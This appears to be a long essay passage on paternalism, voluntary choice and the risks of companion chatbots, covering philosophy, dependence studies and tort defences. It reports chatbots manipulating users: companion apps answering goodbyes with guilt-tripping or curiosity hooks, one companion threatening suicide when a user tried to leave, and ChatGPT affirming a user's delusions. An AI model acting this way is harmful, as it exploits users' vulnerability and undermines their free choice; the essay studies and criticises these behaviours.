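Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. Mill's official on the bridge is a soft paternalist. A hard paternalist would also overrule an informed and voluntary choice.

Arneson illustrates the difference with young adults who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves. They know that older smokers tend to regret starting. A hard paternalist could ban cigarettes to protect them, but a soft paternalist could not, because later regret does not make the original choice less voluntary. By the same reasoning, a soft paternalist could not restrict companion chatbots just because many users will later wish they had spent the time with friends.

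*Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on defining hard paternalism, calls soft paternalism morally uncontroversial. That is nearly right, but Arneson points out that someone could consistently hold that the state should not interfere with a competent adult's free choices, even when they are based on a mistake.

Arneson thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified. He considers it fanatical to rule out an interference on principle when it is slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous. A seat belt law takes very little of drivers' freedom, whereas a religious government that dictates how people must live takes nearly all of it. A reminder to take a break after three hours with a chatbot would be among the slightest interferences. One could reply that slight interferences add up, and that the regulator who wants them also decides which are slight.

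Many rules for chatbots would not restrict the user. Feinberg directed his objections at criminal prohibitions, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Mill thought that safety precautions for workers in dangerous jobs raised few questions of liberty, because the law imposes them on the employer. A requirement to test a chatbot before release would similarly apply to the company. As with the skydiver, a user's voluntary choice is a better objection to a ban than to a requirement of this kind.

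### Whether anyone can accept an unknown risk

If ignorance makes a choice less voluntary, and nobody knows how dangerous chatbots are, it may seem that nobody can voluntarily accept the danger. The argument can take this form:

1. A person accepts a risk voluntarily only if she knows what risk she is accepting.
2. To know that, she must know roughly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
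3. Nobody knows roughly how likely a chatbot is to cause serious psychological harm.
4. So nobody who uses a chatbot voluntarily accepts that risk.

*Back to WHAT?* makes a similar argument about COVID-19 challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It says that early in the pandemic, enrolling even scientists who studied the virus would have been hard to justify, because the most knowledgeable people were still "deeply ignorant" of the virus's effects.

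The first premise is plausible. Carbonell's *Intentional is not voluntary. An epistemic approach* discusses a woman who donates money without knowing that it finances child exploitation. She donates voluntarily but does not voluntarily finance exploitation. Feinberg imagines a sportsman who goes out on a frozen lake believing he has a 1% chance of falling through. The real chance is 99%, so the risk he is running is much larger than the one he chose.

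The third premise is true for now, at least of severe harms such as psychosis.

The second premise is the weak one. Feinberg considered people who smoked marijuana when almost nobody had smoked it heavily for a lifetime, so no doctor could tell them their chances of illness. He thought they could still accept the risk voluntarily if they knew what little science had found, how limited that knowledge was, and that worse news might come. A person who understands all this has decided to take a chance on something uncertain, as people do when they emigrate or marry, and is not making a mistake.

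Feinberg borrowed Aristotle's distinction between acting *in* ignorance and acting *because of* ignorance. Someone who would have made the same choice with full information acts only in ignorance. But an outsider usually cannot tell which of the two happened, and the person may not know either.

A better second premise is that a person runs a risk voluntarily only if they know what others have found out about it and roughly how much is still unknown. The conclusion would then cover only users who lack this knowledge. That is probably most users, but the conclusion would no longer hold for unknown risks in general.

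Feinberg also distinguished ignorance that nobody can yet remedy, as with marijuana, from ignorance that the person could remedy by asking, as with the ice. Chatbots involve a third kind, which the user can do nothing about but the company could reduce by studying its user accounts.

### The trial volunteer and the early smoker

In a first-in-human trial, researchers give a new drug to people for the first time, often to healthy volunteers who take part for the payment. The researchers may know very little about the chance of serious harm, and they should tell volunteers so. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* describes clearly communicating the uncertainties and the measures to limit harm as a core obligation of informed consent.

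The volunteer has more than a warning. Although nobody has taken this drug before, many people have taken part in similar trials, and *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* reports that headaches and stomach trouble are common while serious harm is rare. According to *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, researchers begin with doses they expect to have almost no effect. They also have a duty to minimise the risk, however much the volunteer would accept. Even a paper in favour of COVID-19 challenge trials, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, examines whether the risk is at the necessary minimum and below a cap that applies even to consenting volunteers.

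So the volunteer is a good example of someone who voluntarily accepts an unknown risk, provided she does not need the money so badly that she has no acceptable alternative.

Suppose a man began smoking in the 1920s with no suspicion that cigarettes could kill him. Nobody forced him, and he may have enjoyed every cigarette. But he did not accept a risk of lung cancer, any more than Elizabeth accepted the exploitation. Perhaps he would have smoked even if he had known. If he kept smoking after the evidence came out, that doesn't settle the matter, because he was probably addicted by then.

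| | Trial volunteer | Early smoker | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that serious harm is possible | yes | no | some do, from the news |
| Knows what researchers have not found out | yes, if the consent process works | no | rarely |
| Knows how often similar products do serious harm | yes, rarely | no | no |
| Somebody else limits the dose | yes | no | seldom, for adults |
| Somebody watches for harm | yes | no | software does, imperfectly |

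In 2024, Irwin was like the early smoker. He used a product that seemed harmless, and his lawyers' account mentions nothing that would have made him suspect it could endanger his sanity. Someone who starts using ChatGPT in December 2026, after a year of lawsuits and news reports, is more likely to know that some users have had breakdowns, and in that respect is closer to the volunteer.

But she has few of the volunteer's protections. A trial participant cannot choose to take fifty times the dose, whereas Irwin ended up sending about fifty times as many messages a day as he had over the winter. She also did not sign up for an experiment. She may want help with a spreadsheet and run the risk only because the same program will also discuss her marriage at two in the morning.

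### What a notice would change

A notice saying "long-term effects are unknown" would make the user's position slightly less like the smoker's. Such a notice would be hard to oppose on grounds of liberty. *On Liberty* defends warning labels on poisons because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he has bought.

Still, this notice would have done little for Irwin. It doesn't say what sort of effect to worry about, so a reader might think of eyestrain or laziness. It also refers to the wrong period, since the effect on Irwin took only weeks. A more useful notice would say that some people, including people with no psychiatric history, have lost touch with reality during long conversations, and that nobody knows how often the chatbot is the cause.

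A notice can also mislead if the company knows more than it admits. A park warden who has measured the ice and found it thin can't honestly put up a sign saying that its thickness is unknown. Skaters who went ahead would be choosing out of ignorance that he could have corrected. A chatbot company can honestly call something "unknown" only if it has made a reasonable effort to find out.

People also react to uncertainty in different ways. *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* reports interviews with British adults about being deliberately infected with the coronavirus. Some said they would refuse because doctors knew so little about the virus. A 46-year-old thought he would probably be fine because he was slim, ate well and exercised. A chatbot user with no history of mental illness could easily reason the same way, and Irwin's case suggests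 that this reasoning might be wrong.

A risk that people accept as unknown can later turn out better or worse than they imagined. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* gives an estimated chance of death of about 1 in 3,300 for young people in March 2020, and of 1 in 250,000 for young, healthy volunteers by the time researchers submitted a British trial for review. Meanwhile, doctors were learning about Long Covid, so the known risk of lasting illness went up. A chatbot user who accepted the uncertainty one year has not accepted whatever researchers discover the next. The company would have to tell her what they found and, if the news were bad enough, ask for her consent again.

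A good notice could make the risk voluntary enough for a calm, well-informed adult with other things to do and other people to talk to. It would be less useful to anyone who lacked one of those advantages.

### A 14-year-old

Mill's exception for children still leaves a 14-year-old some choices. On Feinberg's sliding scale, she can decide to use a chatbot for algebra, since little can go wrong, but she is not in a position to accept a risk of dependence or suicide. The notice would not change that, because she lacks judgment and experience as well as information.

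Both choices may involve the same app. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a collection of responses to an article on teenagers, Jonathan Zittrain and other Harvard contributors point out that a chatbot that helps with calculus can turn into a friend and then a therapist with nothing to mark the change. A bank, by contrast, cannot quietly convert a savings account into one for trading with borrowed money. They would require a minor to choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor, at the start of each conversation, and would hold the chatbot to that role until the end.

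Another contributor wants to prohibit emotionally immersive companions for minors. The Harvard contributors think that keeping teenagers away from chatbots entirely would also do harm, because they will need to know how to use them. But the two proposals overlap, since the second would also have companies switch off the companion role below a certain age. Character.AI has partly done this. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that, after a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old, the company began limiting under-18s to two hours a day and phasing out their open-ended chats.

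A parent's permission could fill part of the gap, as it does for school trips. But a parent who agrees to a child using a chatbot for homework has not agreed to the child confiding in it, and may never see the conversations where that happens.

### An adult whose judgment deteriorates

Over two days in late May 2025, Irwin sent ChatGPT an average of one message every two minutes, including the nights. Mill's phrase "state of excitement or absorption" describes this well, although he used it when discussing a man crossing an unsafe bridge.

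The sensible decision Irwin made in March 2024 does not cover those two days. A man who goes out to get drunk knows that drink will cloud his judgment, so his sober choice partly covers what he does later. Irwin had no such warning about ChatGPT, and by the time he needed to reconsider, he was probably in no state to do so.

In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, the philosopher Rini (2023) argues that people who get used to conversation partners that always defer to them will gradually become worse at governing themselves. She draws on Kant and on Jean Piaget's studies of children but has no data on chatbot users, so her argument is little more than a reason to investigate. Dependence can also fluctuate. *The voluntary nature of decision making in addiction* argues that how voluntary an addicted person's choices are depends on their cravings and the options they see. Similarly, a chatbot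 user might find it easy to stop at lunchtime and very hard at 3 a.m.

Soft paternalism allows a temporary interruption to find out whether someone is choosing freely. Hundreds of messages in a day would be a reasonable trigger. A novelist with a deadline might also set it off, but a brief check would take her a minute. Deciding what to do after the check is harder, because a person in a delusion will often insist that he is well, and Feinberg thought that merely eccentric people must be free to go on.

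One way around this is for the user to set restrictions in advance, while he is well, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they could hear the Sirens. A new user could set a nightly limit, or name a friend for the company to contact if his use changed sharply. Even a strict opponent of paternalism should not object, because the user would be choosing the restriction himself.

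### A lonely person with no access to therapy

Pataranutaporn and Mahari ask in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* whether people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when, for many, "the alternative is nothing at all". On Olsaretti's account, that depends on how bad having nothing would be and whether they choose the relationship for that reason.

Suppose a woman is severely depressed, has no close friends, and faces a six-month wait for a therapist. If she confides in a chatbot because she could not bear the six months alone, her choice is not voluntary. If she has the same bad options but talks to it because she enjoys it, and would do so even if she had better ones, she is more like Wendy, and her choice is voluntary. A man who finds his friends dull still has acceptable alternatives, even if he doesn't think so. A regulator could not tell these people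 apart by how much they use the chatbot.

Colburn shows that whether a choice is voluntary also depends on the chooser's beliefs. A bank manager who opens the safe for a robber acts non-voluntarily even if the gun turns out to be empty, because she thought it was loaded. If the depressed woman does not know that a free counselling service would see her next week, her choice is still non-voluntary, but the chatbot could remedy this by telling her about the service.

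The economist Anthony de Jasay objects to this approach in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. Olsaretti compares a man who hands over his money at gunpoint with a worker who must take any wage or suffer severe hardship. De Jasay complains that this counts the worker as forced even though nobody is forcing him. He has a point about blame, since the company did not make the woman lonely or create the waiting list, and the chatbot may be the best thing available to her.

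For that reason, her choice being non-voluntary does not justify taking the chatbot away. Feinberg imagines a mountaineer who can escape a forest fire only by skiing down a dangerous slope. His choice is almost entirely unfree, but stopping him would kill him. But because the woman's choice is non-voluntary, nobody should tell her afterwards that she accepted the consequences. She also has a stronger claim to a safe product than the man with dull friends, because she cannot easily stop using an unsafe one.

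### A relative who never used the chatbot

People in the position of Irwin's mother did not choose to run the risk, so under all the accounts of voluntary choice they did not run it voluntarily. Arneson notes that interfering with someone to protect others who have not consented is not paternalism, so the arguments against paternalism do not apply.

This does not mean that the risk to relatives must be zero. Driving is allowed even though it endangers pedestrians who have not consented to the risk. But if people do accept less risk from hazards imposed on them than from hazards they choose, the stricter standard should apply to relatives, and a product safe enough for its users might not meet it. Mill's treatment of drink suggests one way to protect relatives without restricting every user. He would not have restricted ordinary drunkenness, but he would have placed a special restriction on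 a man who had already been violent when drunk. A company could likewise apply tighter limits to an account after its owner had threatened somebody.

### The company's responsibility

If a well-informed, calm adult with plenty of friends comes to harm from a risk he chose, the company may still be to blame. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, calls voluntariness a necessary condition for holding people responsible for the bad consequences of their choices. On this view, a user should not have to bear those consequences if his choice was not voluntary. He might have to if it was, but something else could still make the company responsible.

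Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that moral responsibility depends on foresight and control, so a person or company is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. They compare chatbots with novels. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), in which the hero kills himself, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe could not see how people were reading the book or alter the copies they had bought, whereas a chatbot company can detect patterns across conversations and change the product for everyone, as Replika did when its companions were sexually harassing users.

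Voinea and colleagues also describe conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, in which users know that the character is not real. This description fits a woman they mention who has an AI boyfriend and says she doesn't believe in him, but it fits Irwin badly, since he thought his discovery about faster-than-light travel was real. Their case against the companies does not depend on users pretending. If anything, it is stronger for users who have stopped, because they think that companies design chatbots to blur the line between fiction and reality, for example with messages about having missed the user.

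Such a message is mild pressure that most people could ignore, but Feinberg thought mild pressure could still matter. He discusses Steve Lewis, a stuntman who was due to leap over two cars travelling at a hundred miles an hour for a television programme. Lewis lost his nerve and asked to postpone. The director shouted at him to jump because the crew had a plane to catch. He jumped and lost a foot. Nobody had threatened him, but he was tired and frightened, and Feinberg agreed with the jury that the producers should pay. A lonely user who is about to log off at 3 a.m. may be similarly easy to pressure.

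What a company could foresee also limits what it has to answer for. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the first delusion of this kind, but that excuse gets weaker with each case the company learns about, and the company normally learns about these cases before its users do.

The user's choice still matters. A man might read about the breakdowns, switch off every optional safeguard, instruct the chatbot never to disagree with him, and ignore his friends when they worry. He would bear much more of the responsibility for what happens than Irwin does. Even so, his consent would cover only the danger that remains after the company has taken reasonable care, just as a trial volunteer's consent does not entitle researchers to give her a needlessly high dose.

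Mill could not decide whether the law should punish the keeper of a gambling house while leaving the gamblers alone. He was surer about alcohol sellers. He thought the state should not ban them, because moderate drinkers need somewhere to buy alcohol, but *On Liberty* calls the sellers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them. A chatbot company that earns more the longer people talk has the same interest. A flat monthly subscription like Irwin's weakens that interest, because each extra message uses computing power that the company pays for and brings in no money, but the company still wants him to renew.

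## How people start relying on chatbots and how easily they stop

A company that earns more when people talk longer has a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave, but that does not show that users find leaving hard. People may come to depend on a chatbot months after they sign up, so signing up does not show that they chose to depend on it. Researchers have begun to study what happens in those months and what happens when users try to stop.

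### Emotional use that begins with a task

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from AI usually starts by accident. The paper compares it to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate for a while before one mentions something personal. A woman might ask a chatbot to help with a tense email and complain about the colleague she is writing to. The reply is sympathetic, so the next time she is upset, she may go to the chatbot for comfort. Irwin's use developed in much the same way.

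Much of the evidence for this account comes from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the forum's most popular posts. In 10.2% of them, the relationship had grown out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had gone looking for a companion. Accidental starts outnumbered deliberate ones by about three to two, but more than 80% of the posts showed neither. The forum also consists largely of people who already have an AI partner, so it can't show how many people who ask a chatbot for help with an email end up with an AI partner.

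Other studies suggest that people's reasons for using a chatbot don't reliably predict how they come to see it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed gave companionship as their main reason. Yet 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion", including nearly half of those who had given a different main reason. Some may have used these words loosely. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT with heavy users of Replika and found that both groups moved easily between using the chatbots for practical help and for company.

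Many people who rely on a chatbot emotionally probably started using it for something else, although nobody knows what share of ordinary users come to rely on it in this way. Even so, this weakens the third premise of the argument for leniency, that chatbot use is voluntary. A person who opened an account to write emails may never have separately decided whether to confide in the program. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that chatbots notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, which would at least give users who read the notice a chance to decide.

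### Choosing a listener and getting the other one

People who confide in AI may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is weak evidence of how the AI affected them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked American adults to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a listener, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation.

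Participants knew whether their listener was a human or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The final analysis covered 944 people.

The AI did best among people who had asked for it. On a seven-point scale, those who chose the AI and got it were 1.2 points more satisfied than those who chose the AI and got a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI were also about half a point more satisfied than those who talked to humans, but they did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. Choosing the AI may not have caused this difference, though, because people who already like talking to AI would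 be more likely both to choose it and to enjoy it.

Afterwards, participants said whether they would prefer to talk to an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap also appeared among people who had at first wanted to talk to a human. This is path dependence, meaning that an earlier experience, even one a person did not choose, influences what she later prefers.

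The numbers of participants in each group show that 67.7% of the people who talked to the AI had already chosen it beforehand, so the 70.1% who preferred it afterwards was an increase of only about two percentage points. Among those who talked to a human, the share preferring AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the later gap between the groups therefore came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, and the later question specified a "stranger", so neither change is a precise measure. Still, the results are at least as much evidence that talking to a human can draw people back from AI as that talking to AI draws them in.

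After talking to the AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human rated its support as highly as those who chose the AI had expected to rate it. Human listeners were much less judgmental than participants had feared, but people who had asked for a human received less support than they had hoped for.

The same paper reports participants' preferences from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both AI and humans.

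| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. The impersonal group's preferences hardly moved, which supports this. But among people who could discuss anything, willingness to choose AI rose nearly as much as in the personal group, although only about a tenth of their conversations counted as emotional support. A little personal talk may be enough to cause the shift, or something else about free conversation may cause it. After a month, far more people in every group would still choose a human than an AI.

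The researchers measured only what participants said they would do, not whom they actually turned to when something went wrong. In the two experiments, they asked right after the conversation, while the impression was fresh. The human listeners were also strangers who typed about 15 words at a time, compared with 57 for the AI. A close friend or a therapist might have done much better.

### Liking, habit, dependence and manipulation

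People may keep returning to a chatbot for several reasons, and whether their use is voluntary depends partly on the reason.

| | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The user enjoys the conversations | High ratings after each one |
| Habit | The user returns regularly without much thought | Use continues after the original reason has gone |
| Dependence | The user finds it very hard to stop, even if she wants to | Failed attempts to quit, or distress when access ends |
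| Manipulation | The product gets round the user's judgment, for example through guilt | Users stay longer after such a message without enjoying it more |

Liking a chatbot doesn't make using it less voluntary, and a habit that a person could drop next week makes it only slightly less so. Dependence and manipulation are more serious, and either can occur without the other. A lonely man might come to depend on a chatbot that never manipulates him, and a manipulative message might keep someone in an app for an extra minute even if she never opens it again.

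The evidence on habit is reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on people who either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered the follow-up survey said they had carried on after the trial, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. But the participants did not choose the chatbot themselves, so people who seek one out may behave differently.

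Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, distinguished liking from wanting. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned them to participants at random. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

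Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. By the end of the month, people who had talked to those versions were also about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the largest effect, and the warmest put some people off.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. But they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking each went up or down. Chance alone could put about a quarter of people in each group, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. For warm versions combined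 with emotional topics, it was one extra person for every 11. The effect is modest, but the conversations were short and the trial lasted only a month.

Real conversations also often show signs of heavy reliance without obvious harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. They examined 114 Replika and Character.AI conversations donated by adults. At least one behaviour connected with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in fewer than a tenth of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of the conversations. Transcripts can miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a lapsed friendship, but these figures are a reason not to treat every affectionate or needy message as a sign of harm.

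### Messages that make it harder to say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which lets the software detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond to these goodbyes. A language model posing as a user chatted for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked them for manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, or ignoring the goodbye.

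The rates varied widely:

- PolyBuzz: 59.0%
- Talkie: 57.0%
- Replika: 31.0%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: 0%

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and about 31% with it. Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid such replies. The other companies may not write them on purpose, since a model trained on human conversation might produce a clingy goodbye without being designed to, and users create the characters on some of these apps. But a company that knows about the replies and leaves them in place is still responsible for that decision.

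De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such messages keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. After the ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. Even the least effective manipulative message, in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user and begged them not to leave, kept people for 42 seconds.

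Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment or guilt did. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users replied politely, as if they did not want to offend the chatbot.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay people who are leaving by a minute or so, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can make them dependent or keep them using it from one month to the next. The researchers also decided when participants should say goodbye, so nobody was leaving to go to bed or get back to work. Users who close the app without saying goodbye would never see these messages.

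Competition between apps may not remove the tactic. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read and rated one of the replies. They disliked threats and neediness, and said such replies would make them consider giving up the app. The hint about one more thing, which had delayed people longest, did not have this effect, even though people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

### Users who tried to stop

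Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A man who wanted to leave an app called Kindroid went back because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they talked. Another woman tried to end things with a companion that criticised her clothes, and it threatened to kill itself. The company's product sent that threat, but the company may not have written anything like it, because somebody had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel.

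Recruitment through online forums probably favoured people with strong attachments to their chatbots. Even so, six of the 16 relationships had ended, four of them within three months. People could evidently leave, though some found it upsetting.

Guilt can also keep people from leaving, even when the chatbot doesn't plead with them to stay. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew his companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. Friendships between people often fade when somebody moves away or changes jobs, but a chatbot remains available indefinitely, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this leaves users without a natural point to stop.

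Some teenagers describe repeated failures to quit. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), users of Character.AI report deleting the app when they were thinking clearly and reinstalling it when they felt low. One had done so "countless times". In about 11% of the narratives, the user asked for advice on quitting. People who quit easily have little reason to write about it on Reddit, so these narratives show that some users struggle to quit but not how many.

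Finding something to replace the chatbot may work better than deleting it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that deleting the app or account was one of the most common methods users tried, with mixed results. Hobbies such as drawing, gaming and writing stories seemed to help more. Making human friends helped all four people who had used a chatbot for company, but none of the three who had used one for escapist role-play. These numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense because a new friend can replace a chatbot's company more directly than its fantasy world.

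Most ordinary users can probably stop using chatbots for a while if they have a reason. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They offered a randomly chosen half $40 a week to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and asked the others to give them up for one day. Software blocked 36 services in their browsers. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 had followed the rules throughout.

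The researchers accepted only people willing to stop for the money, which probably excluded many who would have found it difficult. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. People who believe they have cut down may be mistaken.

### Whether the new preference is the user's own

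A defender of leniency could accept all these findings and still argue that a preference changed by a good experience is the person's own. A woman who dreads counselling, tries it, and wants to go back has learned something about counselling. Likewise, the people who wanted a human listener and got an AI learned that it could support them better than they had expected. Experience shapes all preferences, so a regulator who ignored preferences for that reason would have to ignore all of them.

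Many users rely on chatbots by choice. Someone might discover by accident that a chatbot helps her think through an argument with her sister, but if she could stop using it tomorrow, her reliance is still voluntary.

But people learn from a good experience only about the effects they can notice. Someone who tries an AI for five minutes learns almost nothing about what a year of confiding in it would do to a friendship. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave it up for a day, and they saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or relatives questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The effect on loneliness was only a tenth of a standard deviation, but few users would have known to consider it when deciding how much to use ChatGPT.

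The reply also depends on the assumption that people want more of something because it is good for them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used the warm versions came to want AI companionship more, even as they found the conversations less engaging. Excitement also fades while attachment deepens in many marriages, but participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, and a month with the warm versions brought no measurable improvement in their mental health or social lives.

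Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit. A teenager who keeps reinstalling an app is in a similar position. He wants both to open the app and to be rid of it, and both wishes are his own, so the first does not show that he relies on the app freely. His return is even weaker evidence of what he wants if the company's messages play on his guilt when he tries to leave.

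Relying on a chatbot can also remove the alternatives that made it a free choice. Suppose a woman starts telling a chatbot about her problems because it is easier than ringing a friend, though each time she could ring the friend instead. After a year, the friend may have stopped expecting her calls, and she may have nobody else to talk to. If she then continued only because being alone was unacceptable, her use would be non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account, even though a series of free choices had led to it.

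In the experiments that assigned participants a listener, those who said they would choose the AI next time were thinking of a conversation that had gone well. The researchers did not ask whether they would accept a small risk of delusion in exchange for more such conversations.

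## The user's choice as a defence in court

If Irwin's case reaches a jury, OpenAI could argue that he chose to use ChatGPT and should bear at least part of the consequences. American courts have long dealt with such arguments in cases about amusement parks, ski slopes and power tools. The rules come from tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people seek compensation, and they vary somewhat by state.

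### How tort law treats a chosen risk

In the 1920s a young man named James Murphy stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made people fall over. He fell and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court rejected his claim in 1929 because he had watched other people tumble and knew what the ride did. This defence is called assumption of risk. To use it, a company normally has to show that the injured person knew of the specific danger and freely accepted it. A vague sense that something might go wrong is not enough. The court added that the case would have been different if the danger had been hidden, or so serious that visitors would expect somebody to have taken precautions.

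The defence is weaker in many states than it was in Murphy's day. In 1992 California's Supreme Court distinguished dangers that are part of an activity from dangers that a company adds through carelessness. A ski resort does not have to flatten the bumps on a slope, because skiers come for them, but it must keep its tow ropes in working order. If the company has broken a duty, a customer who knowingly took the risk usually receives reduced damages rather than none. Courts have mostly applied the rule about built-in dangers to sports and amusements. If they extended it to chatbots, a tendency to endorse delusions would be more like a faulty tow rope than a bump, because people can have a useful conversation without it.

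Comparative fault reduces compensation when the injured person was careless too. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $2 million and finds a user 60% responsible. In California he would receive $800,000. In Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claims by people more than half at fault, he would get nothing. Unlike assumption of risk, comparative fault can apply even if the user did not know of the danger, as long as a careful person would have acted differently.

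A company can also argue that the customer misused the product. This argument defeats a claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. A carmaker, for example, can reasonably foresee that some drivers will speed, even though speeding is illegal.

A manufacturer must also warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered with the science of the time, unless they are obvious. A good warning gives users the knowledge that the assumption-of-risk defence requires. A company that says nobody could have known of a danger will struggle to persuade a jury that the user knew. But the lack of a warning did not cause a user's injury if he would have ignored one.

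A design can be defective even if the company gave a warning. California courts ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, and whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Both tests concern the product, so the user's willingness to take the risk has little effect on the result.

Courts long treated a person's decision to die by suicide as an independent cause that broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have custody of the person, and for defendants who had caused the mental illness behind the death. In 1960 a California appeal court held that a careless defendant was liable under the second exception if the injury had left the person with an impulse they could not control, but not if the person understood the act and could have stopped. Many courts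 now put more weight on whether the defendant could have foreseen the death.

| Rule | What the user's choice can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of risk | Reduce or defeat the claim if he knew the danger and accepted it freely | Cover a danger he did not know about |
| Comparative fault | Reduce the damages | In California, remove them unless he was wholly to blame |
| Misuse | Defeat the claim if nobody could have foreseen the use | Excuse the company for a use it expected |
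| Duty to warn | Defeat the claim if a warning would have changed nothing | Stand in for a warning he needed and never had |
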